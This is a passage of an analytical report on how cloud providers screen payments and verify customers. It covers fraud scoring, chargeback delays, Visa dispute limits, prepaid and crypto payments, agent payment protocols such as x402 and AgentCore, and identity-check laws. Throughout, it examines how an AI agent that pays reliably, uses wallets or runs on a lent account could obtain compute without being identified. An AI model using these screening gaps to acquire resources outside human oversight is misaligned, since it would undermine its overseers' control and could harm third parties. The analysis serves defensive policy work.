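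Cloud providers often save a card at sign-up and charge it later. Radar can also evaluate the card when it is saved, but the merchant has to turn this on and can't use Radar to send those cases to its reviewers.

Stripe says that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. At those rates, about half of the payments Radar blocks would be legitimate even if it caught every fraudulent one.

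### Late and missing labels

Chargebacks can take months to arrive. Han and colleagues measured the delay for Ant's payments from April and May 2026. Of the chargebacks that had come in by late October, 64% arrived within 30 days of the payment, 85% within 60, 94% within 90 and 99% within 120.

The wait is longer for a postpaid account because the provider charges the card later. Suppose a customer opens an account on January 1 and the provider first charges the card on February 1. If Ant's delays apply, the provider has to wait until May 2 to be 94% sure that any eventual dispute has already arrived, and by then the customer has had four months of computing.

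*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this wait the "blind period" and treats it as a permanent feature of fraud detection. Fraudsters can change their methods while their payments still look statistically ordinary. A provider that watches only for unusual inputs would not notice the change until the disputes arrived.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes two effects of late labels. If the delay is unrelated to the outcome and to the model's decision, the measured performance is correct but out of date. If the outcome or the decision affects which outcomes the provider sees, the measurement is biased.

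Card payments have both problems. Nobody confirms that a payment was honest, so a recent payment looks good until someone disputes it. If a model were trained on payments that are all 30 days old, about a third of the eventual chargebacks would be labeled as good payments. Waiting 120 days nearly removes this error, but the training data is then older.

Blocked payments never get an outcome, however long the provider waits. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at eBay there were 2.06 million approved payments to train on and another 3.91 million that older systems had blocked. A model trained only on the approved payments learns from a narrower and safer population than the one it has to judge.

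To address this, they had a language model write the formula that rewards or penalizes the fraud system's decisions during training. Because the outcome of a blocked payment is unknown, the final formula relied mainly on eBay's newest risk score for those payments. In a later test, the new system and eBay's existing score were each set to catch 80% of fraud by value. Of the money the new system blocked, 55% was fraudulent, compared with 47% for the existing score.

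That gain is useful, but it is less certain because Qu and colleagues took their labels on September 1, when the July payments were only one to two months old. If disputes reach eBay as slowly as they reach Ant, between 15% and 36% of July's chargebacks were still missing. The experiment also can't show whether the new formula is right about the blocked payments, because their true outcomes are unknown.

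The more direct solution is to let some risky payments through. Stripe alters the reported score of a small subset of payments to measure its models and gather data for new ones. This is the same idea as admitting a random sample of flagged sign-ups, and it presumably exposes Stripe's merchants to a little more fraud.

### Why a customer who always pays counts as good

The absence of a dispute is weak evidence even after a long wait. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) sets this out for audits, and much of the reasoning carries over to payments. Let T = 1 if a case is really fraudulent and Y = 1 if somebody has confirmed it. If a fraudulent case escapes confirmation with probability η, then

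P(Y = 1) = (1 − η) × P(T = 1)

If 1% of cases are fraudulent and η, the share of fraud that goes unconfirmed, is 20%, then 0.8% of cases are recorded as fraud. A label of Y = 0 means only that nobody has confirmed fraud. The audit model assumes that confirmations are always right, which is too generous for card disputes because people sometimes dispute purchases they made themselves. It also assumes that η is the same for every case.

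With cards, η varies widely. It is low for stolen cards, because their owners have a strong reason to report them. Now let T = 1 include any customer the provider would have refused had it known who they were. Some of these customers give a false name but pay with their own money. No one has lost anything, so there is no dispute. For this group η is 1, and the share of confirmed cases is zero however many such customers there are, so collecting more data of the same kind would not reveal them.

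The reliably paying agent belongs to this group, and each bill it pays gives the model another example of a good payment. Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* lists successful transactions, alongside disputes and confirmed fraud, as outcomes a scoring model learns from. The agent's later payments may also go through fewer checks than its first. For subscriptions run through Stripe's billing product, Radar's fraud models score only the first payment, though the merchant's rules still apply to the rest.

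McKenzie points out that companies whose customers send bulk email use payment screening partly to keep out spammers. This works as long as spammers tend to pay with bad cards. If they pay with good ones, the company needs a model trained on spam complaints.

A cloud provider could do something similar with Stripe's *Custom fraud models*, which lets a business attach its own data to payments and get a score trained on them. New inputs won't help much if the model is still predicting disputes, so the provider would also need other labels, such as accounts it had closed for attacking other networks. Stripe now advertises tools that target something other than disputes, including pay-as-you-go abuse and telling bad bots from legitimate agent transactions. An agent that pays and hasn't yet harmed anybody would still give such a model no bad example to learn from.

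### When to accept a payment

The break-even rule for sign-ups also works for a single payment. Let p be the probability that the payment is fraudulent and will be reversed. A good payment earns a margin m, while a reversed one loses the cost c of the computing and a fee f. The provider's expected gain from accepting is

(1 − p) × m − p × (c + f)

This is positive when

p < m / (m + c + f)

If m is $30, c is $100 and f is $20, the threshold is 30/150, or 20%. The provider receives the customer's $130 payment and then gives it back, so it loses only the $100 it spent on the service and the $20 fee.

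The fee should include all the costs of a dispute. McKenzie mentions a price of about $15 for the dispute process, and staff time for gathering evidence is an additional cost.

The threshold depends heavily on the business:

| Sale | Margin if good | Loss if reversed | Accept below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 of computing that costs $100 to provide | $30 | $120 | 20% |
| The same sale on servers that would have stood idle, at a cost of $10 | $120 | $30 | 80% |
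| A $5 server that costs $2 to provide | $3 | $22 | 12% |
| A food delivery | $2 | about $38 | 5% |

In the food delivery example, which comes from ByteByteGo, one fraudulent order cancels the profit from nearly 19 good ones. The other figures are illustrative. The dispute fee makes up most of the loss on the $5 server, so a provider of very cheap machines may have to be stricter than one that sells larger ones.

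The margin should also include the future purchases the provider would lose. ByteByteGo cites a survey in which 33% of consumers said they would stop shopping at a business after one false decline. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but a customer turned away by one cloud provider can easily go to another.

The provider can also ask for 3-D Secure. If this stops 90% of fraud and drives away 10% of good customers, then with the $30 margin and the $120 loss, asking is the best choice when p is between 2.7% and 69%. Below that range the provider should accept the payment, and above it the provider should refuse. The calculation ignores the cost of the check. It also ignores any shift of liability to the issuer, which would make 3-D Secure more attractive.

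### Card-network limits on disputes

A merchant isn't free to accept as much fraud as it finds profitable, because the card networks monitor disputes. Since June 2025 Visa has done this through a single program, the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program. An acquirer is the bank that receives card payments on a merchant's behalf. Visa (2025) defines the main ratio, for payments made without the physical card, as

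(fraud reports + disputes) / settled transactions

Visa calculates it every month. A payment made with a stolen card can count twice, once when the issuer reports the fraud and again when the cardholder's dispute arrives, although Visa leaves out some cases that merchants resolve early. These are the limits as they stand in 2026:

| Who and where | Ratio | Minimum monthly count |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants in the US, Canada, the EU and Asia-Pacific | 1.5%, down from 2.2% before April 1, 2026 | 1,500 |
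| Merchants in Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Merchants in Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 2.2% | 150, worth at least $75,000 |
| Acquirers, "above standard" | 0.5% | 1,500 in most regions |
| Acquirers, "excessive" | 0.7% | 1,500 in most regions |

Visa has a separate limit for card guessing, which a merchant reaches when it has at least 300,000 suspect authorization requests in a month and they make up at least 20% of the total. Declined requests count, so a provider whose sign-up page attracts card testers could exceed the limit without selling them anything.

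The minimum count of 1,500 fraud reports and disputes exempts many smaller companies from the main merchant limit. A provider that makes 40,000 card charges a month reaches that count only when reports and disputes equal 3.75% of its charges, while one that makes 100,000 reaches it at 1.5%.

A merchant that breaches the limit more than once in 12 months pays $8 for each further dispute or fraud report, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a notice from the processor Checkout.com. The fee raises f in the acceptance formula from $20 to $28. That lowers the threshold from 20% to 19%, or to 18% if the payment counts twice, so the fee alone would hardly change what a merchant accepts.

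The ratio has a much larger effect. Suppose a provider takes 200,000 payments a month with 4,000 disputes and fraud reports, a ratio of 2%. To get down to 1.5%, it starts refusing payments that have a 10% chance of fraud, where each fraudulent payment would add one to the count. It has to refuse about 11,800 payments, of which about 10,600 come from honest customers. Each refused payment was worth $15 on average (90% of $30 minus 10% of $120), so the provider gives up about $176,000 a month. Paying the $8 fee on all 4,000 disputes and reports would cost it $32,000.

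Merchants with too many disputes can lose the ability to take cards, which would be close to fatal for a self-service cloud company. That risk can lead a provider to refuse customers who are profitable on average, even after dispute fees.

Acquirers also press merchants to keep their ratios down, because Visa holds acquirers to a lower limit. A merchant with a ratio of 1.4% is within Visa's limit for merchants but at twice the level that makes an acquirer's whole portfolio "excessive". *Visa VAMP's Tighter Threshold Is Now Live*, by Justt, which sells dispute management, warns merchants that their acquirer's internal thresholds may be stricter than Visa's. A merchant's contract with its acquirer may therefore matter more than Visa's published limits.

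Mastercard's own program starts at 100 chargebacks a month, according to Beancount's *Visa and Mastercard Just Tightened Chargeback Monitoring Again*, so it can reach companies far too small for Visa's. Beancount is a secondary source, so a provider should ask its acquirer for the exact rule, including the ratio that goes with the count.

Visa's formula counts transactions regardless of size. A provider that charges honest customers weekly instead of monthly has about four times as many good transactions in the denominator, but a stolen card charged four times can also produce four disputes. An AI agent that pays reliably adds only good transactions, so a provider close to the limit would have a financial reason to keep it as a customer.

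## Deciding which payment instruments to accept

A provider usually decides which kinds of payment to accept before it checks any card or scores any payment. This is easy to enforce for cards, because the provider can usually tell from the first digits of the number whether a card is credit, debit or prepaid. But refusing one kind of payment excludes everyone who tries to use it, including customers who would have had good risk scores.

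### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Can the payer reverse it? | Can the provider charge it again next month? | Who checked the payer's identity? | What does the provider learn from that check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary credit or debit card | Yes, through a dispute, sometimes months later | Yes, if the issuer approves | The issuer, when it opened the account | That the card works, and perhaps that the address matches |
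| Prepaid card | Often, though the holder's rights vary | Only while the balance lasts | The issuer for some cards, nobody for others | That the card works |
| Virtual card | Yes, like the account behind it | Only if the customer's settings allow it | The issuer checked the account holder, who may be the user's employer | That the number works |
| Bank debit | Yes, for days or months | Yes, while the customer's permission lasts | The bank | The account number and, days later, whether the money came |
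| Invoice paid by bank transfer | Rarely, but the customer may never pay | No, the customer sends each payment | The bank, and usually the provider too | Whatever the provider found out for itself |
| Prepayment | As for the instrument used | Not until the balance runs low, and then as for the instrument used | As for the instrument used | As for the instrument used |
| Cryptocurrency | No | Not normally, because the customer sends each payment | Perhaps an exchange, perhaps nobody | A wallet address and its public payment history |

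A virtual card is a card number that a bank or expense-management company issues on an existing account, without a physical card. The account holder can often cap it, restrict it to one merchant or cancel it after a single payment. Those settings protect customers from merchants who overcharge them, but the number may no longer work when a postpaid provider's bill is due.

With a bank debit, the provider pulls money from the customer's bank account, for example through the American ACH system. A card issuer approves or declines a charge within seconds, but a bank can return a debit days later because the account was empty. American consumers generally have 60 days after their bank sends the statement to report a debit they didn't authorize. In the euro area, consumers have eight weeks to request a refund of an ordinary direct debit, and they don't have to give a reason. AWS offers ACH debit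 only to qualifying customers, presumably because of these delays.

Providers extend the most credit to customers they invoice. Suppose a company runs 100 GPUs around the clock at $2 an hour each, receives an invoice at the end of the month and has 30 days to pay. By the due date it owes $144,000 for the first month and has used another $144,000 of computing, so the provider could lose $288,000. Because of this risk, providers usually check a company and agree terms with it before offering invoicing, so they tend to know their invoiced customers much better than those who pay by card.

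Banks must establish who their customers are, so most ordinary cards and bank accounts are linked to someone whose identity has been checked. The cloud provider receives very little of that identity information, but investigators can request it later. If someone uses a server in an attack, investigators with the payment record can ask the card issuer for the cardholder's name, although if the card was stolen, the name will be the victim's. They may also be able to trace a cryptocurrency payment back to an exchange that identified the payer, but sometimes they can trace it only to a wallet that nobody has linked to a person.

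### What providers publish

Google Cloud says it may reject prepaid cards, virtual cards and certain unverified business cards, so a customer can't be sure in advance whether one will be accepted. Google also asks for a card that supports international transactions and automatic recurring payments. Prepaid and virtual cards often don't support recurring payments.

AWS is more permissive and accepts prepaid cards from certain issuers. It advises against them, however, because later charges may fail when the balance runs out, and AWS may then suspend the account. This reason concerns the customer's ability to keep paying, not their identity.

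The rest of AWS's list depends on which Amazon company sells to the customer. The Turkish company accepts Visa, Mastercard and American Express but not Troy, a domestic debit card. The American company accepts most major cards, and ACH debit from those qualifying customers, but doesn't list cryptocurrency. It also accepts the Amazon Store Card, though AWS doesn't accept PayPal or Amazon gift cards anywhere. AWS doesn't explain why it treats the store card and gift cards differently, but a store card is a credit account in somebody's name, unlike a gift card, which can be given to anyone.

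When Hetzner asks a new customer for verification, the customer can either send a copy of a government-issued ID or make a prepayment with their own credit card. Hetzner says the prepayment confirms that the customer has a valid payment method in their name.

A prepayment gives Hetzner money, while an ID document doesn't show that the customer can pay. But a prepayment is weaker evidence of the customer's name, because card issuers often approve payments without comparing the name the customer typed with their own records. Hetzner may reasonably think that a customer who has paid in advance needs less checking. It also returns unused credit only after the customer closes the account and pays every invoice, so the balance works a little like a deposit.

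### What a ban on prepaid cards costs

A ban on prepaid cards can cost more than it saves. Suppose that 4,000 of the 100,000 monthly sign-ups in the earlier example use prepaid cards, and that 10% of those are fraudulent, ten times the average. At $1,440 per fraudulent customer, a ban avoids $576,000 in losses. But it also turns away 3,600 honest customers, who would have brought in $720 of gross profit each, or about $2.6 million in total.

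With these figures, the ban makes the provider money only if an honest prepaid customer is worth less than $160 a year. That is possible, since people who load small sums onto a card may also spend little on servers. A provider that already accepts prepaid cards can check its own records to see how much these customers are worth.

A ban hurts students, people without a credit card and customers in countries where few banks issue cards that work abroad. A ban on virtual cards also blocks employees whose company gives each employee a separate card number for expenses, and many of them work for the kind of business a cloud provider wants as a customer.

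A provider can also accept prepaid cards only for payment in advance. A $50 card then pays for 25 hours on a GPU that costs $2 an hour, after which the service stops with no bill left unpaid.

Prepayment suits people with short jobs better than people who run a website. A customer who pays in advance has to estimate future use, and if the estimate is too low, their site may go down overnight. They also take on a risk that the provider used to carry. Someone with $500 of credit has in effect lent the provider that money, and may not get it back if the provider fails or closes the account.

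### Payment in advance and the reason to ask who is paying

Prepayment prevents unpaid bills, but it doesn't prevent chargebacks on card payments. Suppose someone buys $500 of credit with a stolen card and uses $300 of it before the cardholder disputes the charge. The provider has to return the $500 and pay a dispute fee. It can cancel the unused $200 of credit, but it can't recover the computing already used, which had a list price of $300.

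If the payer can't reverse the payment either, the provider has almost no risk of losing the money, and it earns its margin whoever the customer is. Unless the law requires an identity check, the only financial reason left to make one is the harm the customer might cause.

A provider can adapt the acceptance formula for card payments to this harm. Let m again be the margin on a sale, q the probability that the customer abuses the service and h what one case of abuse costs the provider. The provider gains from the sale on average when

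q < m / h

Suppose a $5 server earns a margin of $3, and one abusive customer costs the provider $150 in staff time and network addresses that other companies start to block. The provider profits as long as fewer than 2% of such customers are abusive. For the $130 sale with a $30 margin, the limit would be 20% if the abuse cost the same.

Suppose that 1% of the $5 customers are abusive, and that an identity check costing $2 per customer would halve that. The check prevents one case of abuse per 200 customers, which saves the provider an average of 75 cents per customer. Since the check costs more than it saves, a provider that considers only its own finances won't run it.

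Counting the victims' losses could reverse the answer. If each case of abuse costs other people $10,000, the same check saves them an average of $50 per customer. They would gain by paying the $2 themselves, but they have no part in the sale and usually don't know which provider the next attack will come from.

The figures are invented, and an identity check may prevent much less than half of abuse, but the gap between the provider's cost and everyone else's doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A provider that bills after use has to learn something about its customers to avoid bad debts, and this happens to benefit other people too. Irreversible prepayment removes that benefit. An AI agent that pays reliably is then as good a customer as any other until it harms somebody.

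Some smaller hosts and GPU marketplaces accept cryptocurrency, though they may still ask for identification or restrict what new customers can run. Many of their customers have ordinary reasons for paying this way, such as living in a country whose cards foreign merchants decline, so these providers don't need to treat every such customer as a suspect. But a provider that accepts cryptocurrency can't rely on payment problems to identify bad customers, and therefore needs to put more effort into handling complaints and watching for attacks from its machines.

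### x402, a protocol for payments by software

AI agents often need to buy things that cost a few cents or less, such as one search of a paid database. Card payments are a poor fit because the minimum fee can exceed the price. Several companies have therefore built systems in which software pays for each request.

The best known is x402, which the American cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed. It uses stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers try to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The payer needs a wallet, which is software that holds a cryptographic key and signs payments with it. Whoever controls the key can spend the money. A payment works as follows:

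1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a document or an answer from an AI model.
2. The server replies with the web's standard code 402, "Payment Required", and gives the price, the token it accepts and the seller's address.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server verifies the payment and settles it on a blockchain, a public record of transactions. It can do this itself or use a service called a facilitator.
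5. The server delivers what the agent asked for and confirms the payment.

According to Cloudflare, a payer using x402 needs only a wallet, not an account or login. The seller can ask for more information, but x402 does not provide the payer's name.

Some facilitators do check the parties. Coinbase screens the payer and recipient of every payment against American sanctions lists and for signs of a risky transaction. If it declines the payment, the buyer keeps the money and the seller doesn't deliver. This screening can catch a wallet already linked to a crime or a sanctioned person, but the seller still doesn't learn who controls the wallet. A seller who verifies payments without a facilitator would have to arrange its own screening.

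Coinbase also describes x402's standard payments as irreversible once executed, so a buyer who wants a refund depends on the seller. Another Coinbase product lets merchants authorize a payment, capture it after delivery and issue refunds, as they would with a card. The merchant still decides whether to give these refunds, whereas a card issuer can force a chargeback even if the merchant objects.

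The amounts are still small. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* reports more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million on two blockchains, an average of about 28 cents. The total is roughly 3% of DigitalOcean's 2025 revenue.

The protocol has prominent supporters, though. *Linux Foundation launches x402 Foundation with 40 members* (Salivio, 2026) reports that a foundation to run it began work in July 2026 with members including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, AWS and Google. Membership doesn't oblige AWS or Google to accept x402 for their own cloud bills. The Linux Foundation, which hosts the new foundation, says the protocol will support cards as well as stablecoins. Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) calls it one of at least two competing standards.

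### Alchemy's gateway

Alchemy, a company that sells access to blockchain data, opened a gateway for agents in February 2026. The agent's wallet serves as both its identity and its means of payment (Crawford, *AI agents can now use Alchemy autonomously, no humans required*). When an agent without credit makes a request, Alchemy replies with a price and payment instructions. The agent uses USDC, a dollar stablecoin, to buy at least $1 of credit, and can then make requests until the balance runs out, with no contract or approval process.

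Alchemy can recognize a returning wallet without needing to know who controls it. Coinbase's facilitator settles the payments, so the sanctions screening presumably applies.

Crawford calls what the agent buys "compute credits", which could mislead readers because the credits pay for looking up prices, balances and other blockchain data, not for a server on which the agent can run its own programs. This probably explains why Alchemy can safely ask so little of the agent, since it is paid in advance and a price lookup can't be used to send spam. A host that rented out ordinary servers on the same terms would also take little financial risk, but it would put other people at much greater risk.

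### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Payments

AWS's system, which involves more people, is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running AI agents. AWS announced a preview of the payment feature on May 7 (*Agents that transact*, 2026). It made the full release on August 18, with support for a second protocol, the Machine Payment Protocol (*AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026).

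A developer needs an AWS account to use AgentCore. The developer connects AgentCore to a wallet service from Coinbase or from Privy, which Stripe owns, and creates a wallet for the end user, the person the agent works for. AWS's *PaymentInstrumentDetails* describes this wallet as managed directly by the end user.

The agent can't pay until the end user has put money into the wallet and given the agent permission to spend it. AWS's *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions* lists several ways to add money, including buying USDC with a card and transferring funds from another wallet. With Coinbase, permission lasts between 7 and 90 days, and the user can revoke it at any time. With Privy, permission lasts until the user revokes it.

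Coinbase's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* adds that the user has to fund the wallet and grant permission through a web page, because Coinbase deliberately offers no programming interface for either step. Developers can also host their own version of the page. Both designs assume that a person is present, but that doesn't establish who the person is. If the user pays by card, the card's issuer has usually identified somebody, but if the money comes from another wallet, whether anyone has been identified depends on where that wallet got it.

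Spending limits protect the user from the agent's mistakes. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* gives the example of an agent that misreads a response as permission to spend, or pays twice after an unexpected retry. Each session therefore has a maximum amount and an expiry time, and AgentCore checks every payment against the remaining budget before signing it. The developer can also see a log of all payments, but neither the limits nor the log screens the agent for the seller.

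### Can an agent pay an AWS bill this way?

AWS describes agents paying other companies, but none of its descriptions include an agent paying an AWS bill. Its preview terms for AgentCore Payments say that the feature passes messages between agents, wallet providers and third-party sellers, and that AWS is neither a party to the payments nor in the flow of funds. Neither claim about AWS's role would be true if an agent used the feature to pay AWS.

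AWS's *AgentCore payments quick start* also separates the agent's spending from the developer's payments to AWS. Developers who choose Coinbase subscribe to its wallet service through AWS's marketplace, and the wallet fees appear on their usual monthly AWS bill. The agent spends USDC from the wallet on outside services, while the developer pays AWS by card or another accepted method. AWS's sign-up and card checks therefore still apply to the developer, who is solely responsible under the terms for the agent's transactions and any disputes.

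An agent could still buy computing from somebody else. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* lists market data, the use of AI models and temporary storage as possible purchases. AWS also says sellers of computing can charge for actual use through an x402 option called "upto". The agent approves a maximum, and when the call is finished, the seller charges for what the agent used. This is much like authorizing and capturing a card payment, but for a single request.

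One company already uses AgentCore Payments to buy answers from AI models through BlockRun, which charges for each call. A model's answer is a much smaller purchase than a rented server, but the payment method would work for either. The seller decides whether the agent also has to identify itself, and may not learn anything that AWS knows about the developer.

### Agents that pay from a person's account

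Other arrangements give the seller an identified customer. In one, Stripe vouches for a signed-in user whose agent opens a Cloudflare account. According to Cloudflare's announcement, the user has to accept its terms of service, and the agent never sees the card number. Stripe limits the agent's spending to $100 a month with any one provider unless the user raises the limit.

The limit keeps Cloudflare's possible losses low, and the user's ordinary payment method lets Cloudflare charge them again next month. The weak point may be identity checks, because Cloudflare says any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's place. A payment company has good reasons to know who its users are, but a coding tool may know little more than an email address. A provider that accepts customers this way should therefore ask each platform how it checks its users' identities.

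Visa and Mastercard also announced programs in 2025, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, that let an AI agent pay with a token linked to a person's existing card. The cardholder remains the payer, and the issuer has already identified them. For a cloud provider, this is close to an ordinary card payment. The cardholder can still dispute the charge, and the provider still doesn't learn from the payment who will use the servers.

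| Arrangement | Who owns the wallet or card | Who was identified | What the seller learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 on its own | Whoever controls the key | Nobody, unless the seller asks | A wallet address |
| Alchemy's gateway | Whoever controls the key | Nobody beyond the wallet | A wallet address that it can recognize again |
| AgentCore Payments | The end user | The developer, to the extent that AWS checks its customers; the end user, to the extent that the wallet service or card issuer does | A wallet address |
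| Stripe and Cloudflare | The signed-in user | The user, by Stripe | The identity Stripe vouches for, and a payment token |
| Card-network programs | The cardholder | The cardholder, by the issuer | That the card works and an agent is using it |

Agents may not always pay in advance. Cloudflare has proposed a version of x402 that delays settlement to allow time for disputes and combines many small charges into one payment. It would work with cards and bank accounts as well as stablecoins. A seller that used it would be extending credit to agents, and would again have a financial reason to find out who owes the money.

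## Verifying who the customer is

A provider can't learn from a payment alone who owes it money or who is responsible for an attack from its servers. It can ask for documents, and some governments require it to. Whatever it asks for, it has three separate questions to answer: whether the card works, whether the card belongs to the person who entered it, and who controls the account.

Providers sometimes treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three. Cloudfleet (2026), a small European cloud company, announced that every account would have to verify a billing address and payment method, which its staff had previously checked by hand when they saw a need. It made the change mainly because free, unverified accounts attract cryptocurrency mining, spam and automated attacks. It told customers that adding these details "simply confirms who is behind the account", but a thief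 with complete card details can supply both the address and the card. The new rule may still reduce abuse, because someone who wants fifty free accounts now needs fifty cards or has to reuse some, which Cloudfleet can notice.

| Check | Does the card work? | Does it belong to this person? | Who controls the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 authorization | Yes, today | Unknown | Unknown |
| 3-D Secure | Probably | Probably, since somebody used the cardholder's phone or bank login | Unknown |
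| Photo ID with a card or bank statement | Unknown | Probably, if the names match | Somebody who has these documents |
| Photo ID with a selfie | Unknown | Only if the provider also compares the names | The person in the selfie, at least on that day |
| Company register | Unknown | Only if the card is in the company's name | A legal entity, but not who logs in |

### Step-up verification in practice

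Most self-service providers ask only a few customers for documents. The earlier example of 100,000 monthly sign-ups shows why: the risk score flagged 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent customers and 1,980 honest ones. Suppose a document check costs $2, stops 90% of the fraudulent customers who face it and drives away 10% of the honest ones:

| | Check everyone | Check only flagged customers |
|---|---|---|
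| Fraudulent customers stopped | 900 | 810 |
| Honest customers lost | 9,900 | 198 |
| Cost of the checks | $200,000 | $5,760 |
| Net gain | –$6.0 million | +$1.0 million |

Checking everyone stops 90 more fraudulent customers and loses about 9,700 more honest ones. The 10% is a guess, but even at 2% the provider would lose money by checking everyone. But step-up verification depends on the risk score, so an account that looks like a good payer never has to show a document.

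Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information* describes a typical check. On rare occasions, when Google sees suspicious activity in a billing account, it emails the customer a form for uploading documents. It may ask for a government photo ID of the account's administrator or owner, and for an image of the payment card or a bank statement. Google gives a narrow purpose for the check, to make sure the customer is the authorized owner of the payment method. Matching names on a passport and a bank statement are much better evidence of ownership than a correct postal code.

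Google may suspend the account if the documents don't arrive by the deadline in the email. Until then, the billing account and its projects stay active. This spares honest customers an outage but lets Google's potential loss grow. A hundred GPUs at $2 an hour each would add $14,400 in three days.

Hetzner may ask a customer for a copy of their ID or a card prepayment before it processes an order, when it has nothing at risk yet. It compares the ID with the registration details. Hetzner doesn't say what happens if the customer provides neither, but presumably the order goes no further. Customers who prepay never show an ID, so the procedure can't guarantee that Hetzner knows who its customers are.

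### What a document and a selfie establish

A copy of a passport shows that the sender has a copy of a passport. To connect the document to the sender, some companies also ask for a selfie. The check usually works like this:

1. The customer photographs the document with a phone.
2. Software examines the layout, the expiry date and the check digits in the machine-readable lines. With a modern passport, the phone may also read the chip, whose contents the issuing country has signed cryptographically.
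3. The customer takes a selfie or a short video, and the software looks for signs that the camera is seeing a live face and not a picture, a mask or generated video.
4. The software compares this face with the photo on the document and calculates how similar they are. It passes clear matches and may send doubtful ones to an employee.

The company has to choose how closely a customer's face must match their passport photo. A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more real customers whose photos are old. NIST found in 2019 that the rate at which many algorithms wrongly matched two different people varied between demographic groups, often by a factor of ten or more, so the same threshold isn't equally strict for everyone.

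A pass is good evidence that a person who looks like the holder of an apparently genuine document took part in the check, but it isn't evidence of who uses the account afterward. This gap is wider for cloud accounts than for most others because customers normally manage servers through software. An administrator creates an access key, gives it to a program and may not log in again for months. The provider sees the same key whether an employee, a script or an AI agent is using it.

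An agent that runs on a willingly lent account therefore doesn't need to be able to pass identity checks, although RepliBench, a British government test suite for AI agents, has an identity check among its tasks. A provider could ask for another selfie when the account's behavior changes. That would catch a buyer who has lost touch with the seller, but a willing lender would take the selfie.

The lender remains answerable for the account, which probably deters some people from lending one, at least if they understand the risk.

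### Company accounts

For a company account, the provider has to establish that the company exists and that the person signing up is authorized to act for it. An official register usually lists the company's name, number, address and directors. An email address at the company's domain, or a letter from a director, helps connect the applicant to the company. An employee's passport can't do this by itself, because it shows who the employee is but not whether the employer approved the account.

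The provider may also want to know the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, possibly through other companies. American financial rules count anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25% of it. A shell company can have a valid registration without doing any business, so the register entry alone may reveal little about who is behind the account.

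Providers usually do more of this for the large customers they invoice than for companies that pay by card.

### Where the law requires identification

Few governments require cloud providers in general to identify their customers, and the rules differ in whether they cover customers at home.

| Rule | Who has to check | Which customers | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US identification proposal, 2024 (never finalized, as far as is known) | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Foreign customers only | Name, address, contact details, means of payment, IP addresses |
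| US remote-access rule, 2026 (in force) | Suppliers of advanced chips and data centers abroad | Mainly companies with links to China and certain other countries | Headquarters and ownership |
| India's CERT-In directions, 2022 (in force) | Data centers, cloud, virtual-server and VPN providers | All, including domestic | Verified name, address and phone number, IP addresses, dates, purpose, ownership |
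| China's real-name rules (in force) | Network operators, including cloud companies in practice | All, including domestic | Real identity, from personal or company documents |
| EU and UK | No general duty on cloud providers | Sanctions apply to all | No standard record |

The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed the American identification rule in January 2024, acting on presidential orders signed by Donald Trump in 2021 and Joe Biden in 2023. According to the National Law Review, the rule aimed to make providers run a written customer identification program and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It also aimed to let the department restrict access for certain foreign people or countries. The rule would have covered free trials. It would not have applied to American customers, but providers would still have had to ask every customer for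 some information to find out who was foreign.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No final version or formal withdrawal appears to have followed, so American cloud providers still have no general duty to verify who their customers are. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but he left his own 2021 order in place.

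The closest thing to a successor is an export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The department had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy certain chips could therefore often rent them in another country. The new rule requires a supplier to get a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that will give such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or one of several other restricted countries.

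An Nvidia H100, a common GPU for AI, has about 15,800 of these units, so the limit is roughly 760 GPUs. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.1 million a month.

The government expects suppliers to keep records of the checks that foreign data centers make on their customers' ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a data center's refusal or inability to provide enough information is a warning sign. Because the rule also covers access through intermediaries, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns suppliers and operators that they may need to know more about their customers' customers. A data center could answer these questions about corporate ownership without knowing who operates any particular server.

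India goes furthest toward identifying ordinary cloud customers. In April 2022, CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, directed providers to keep customers' details for at least five years after the service ends. These include the email and IP address used at registration and the reason for renting. An agent with no operator could state a reason but would have no verified name.

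China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that provide internet access, domain names and several other services to obtain users' real identities and to refuse service to anyone who won't provide them. The law doesn't name cloud servers, but Chinese cloud companies apply real-name registration to servers in mainland China. Individuals register with an identity document, and companies with a business license.

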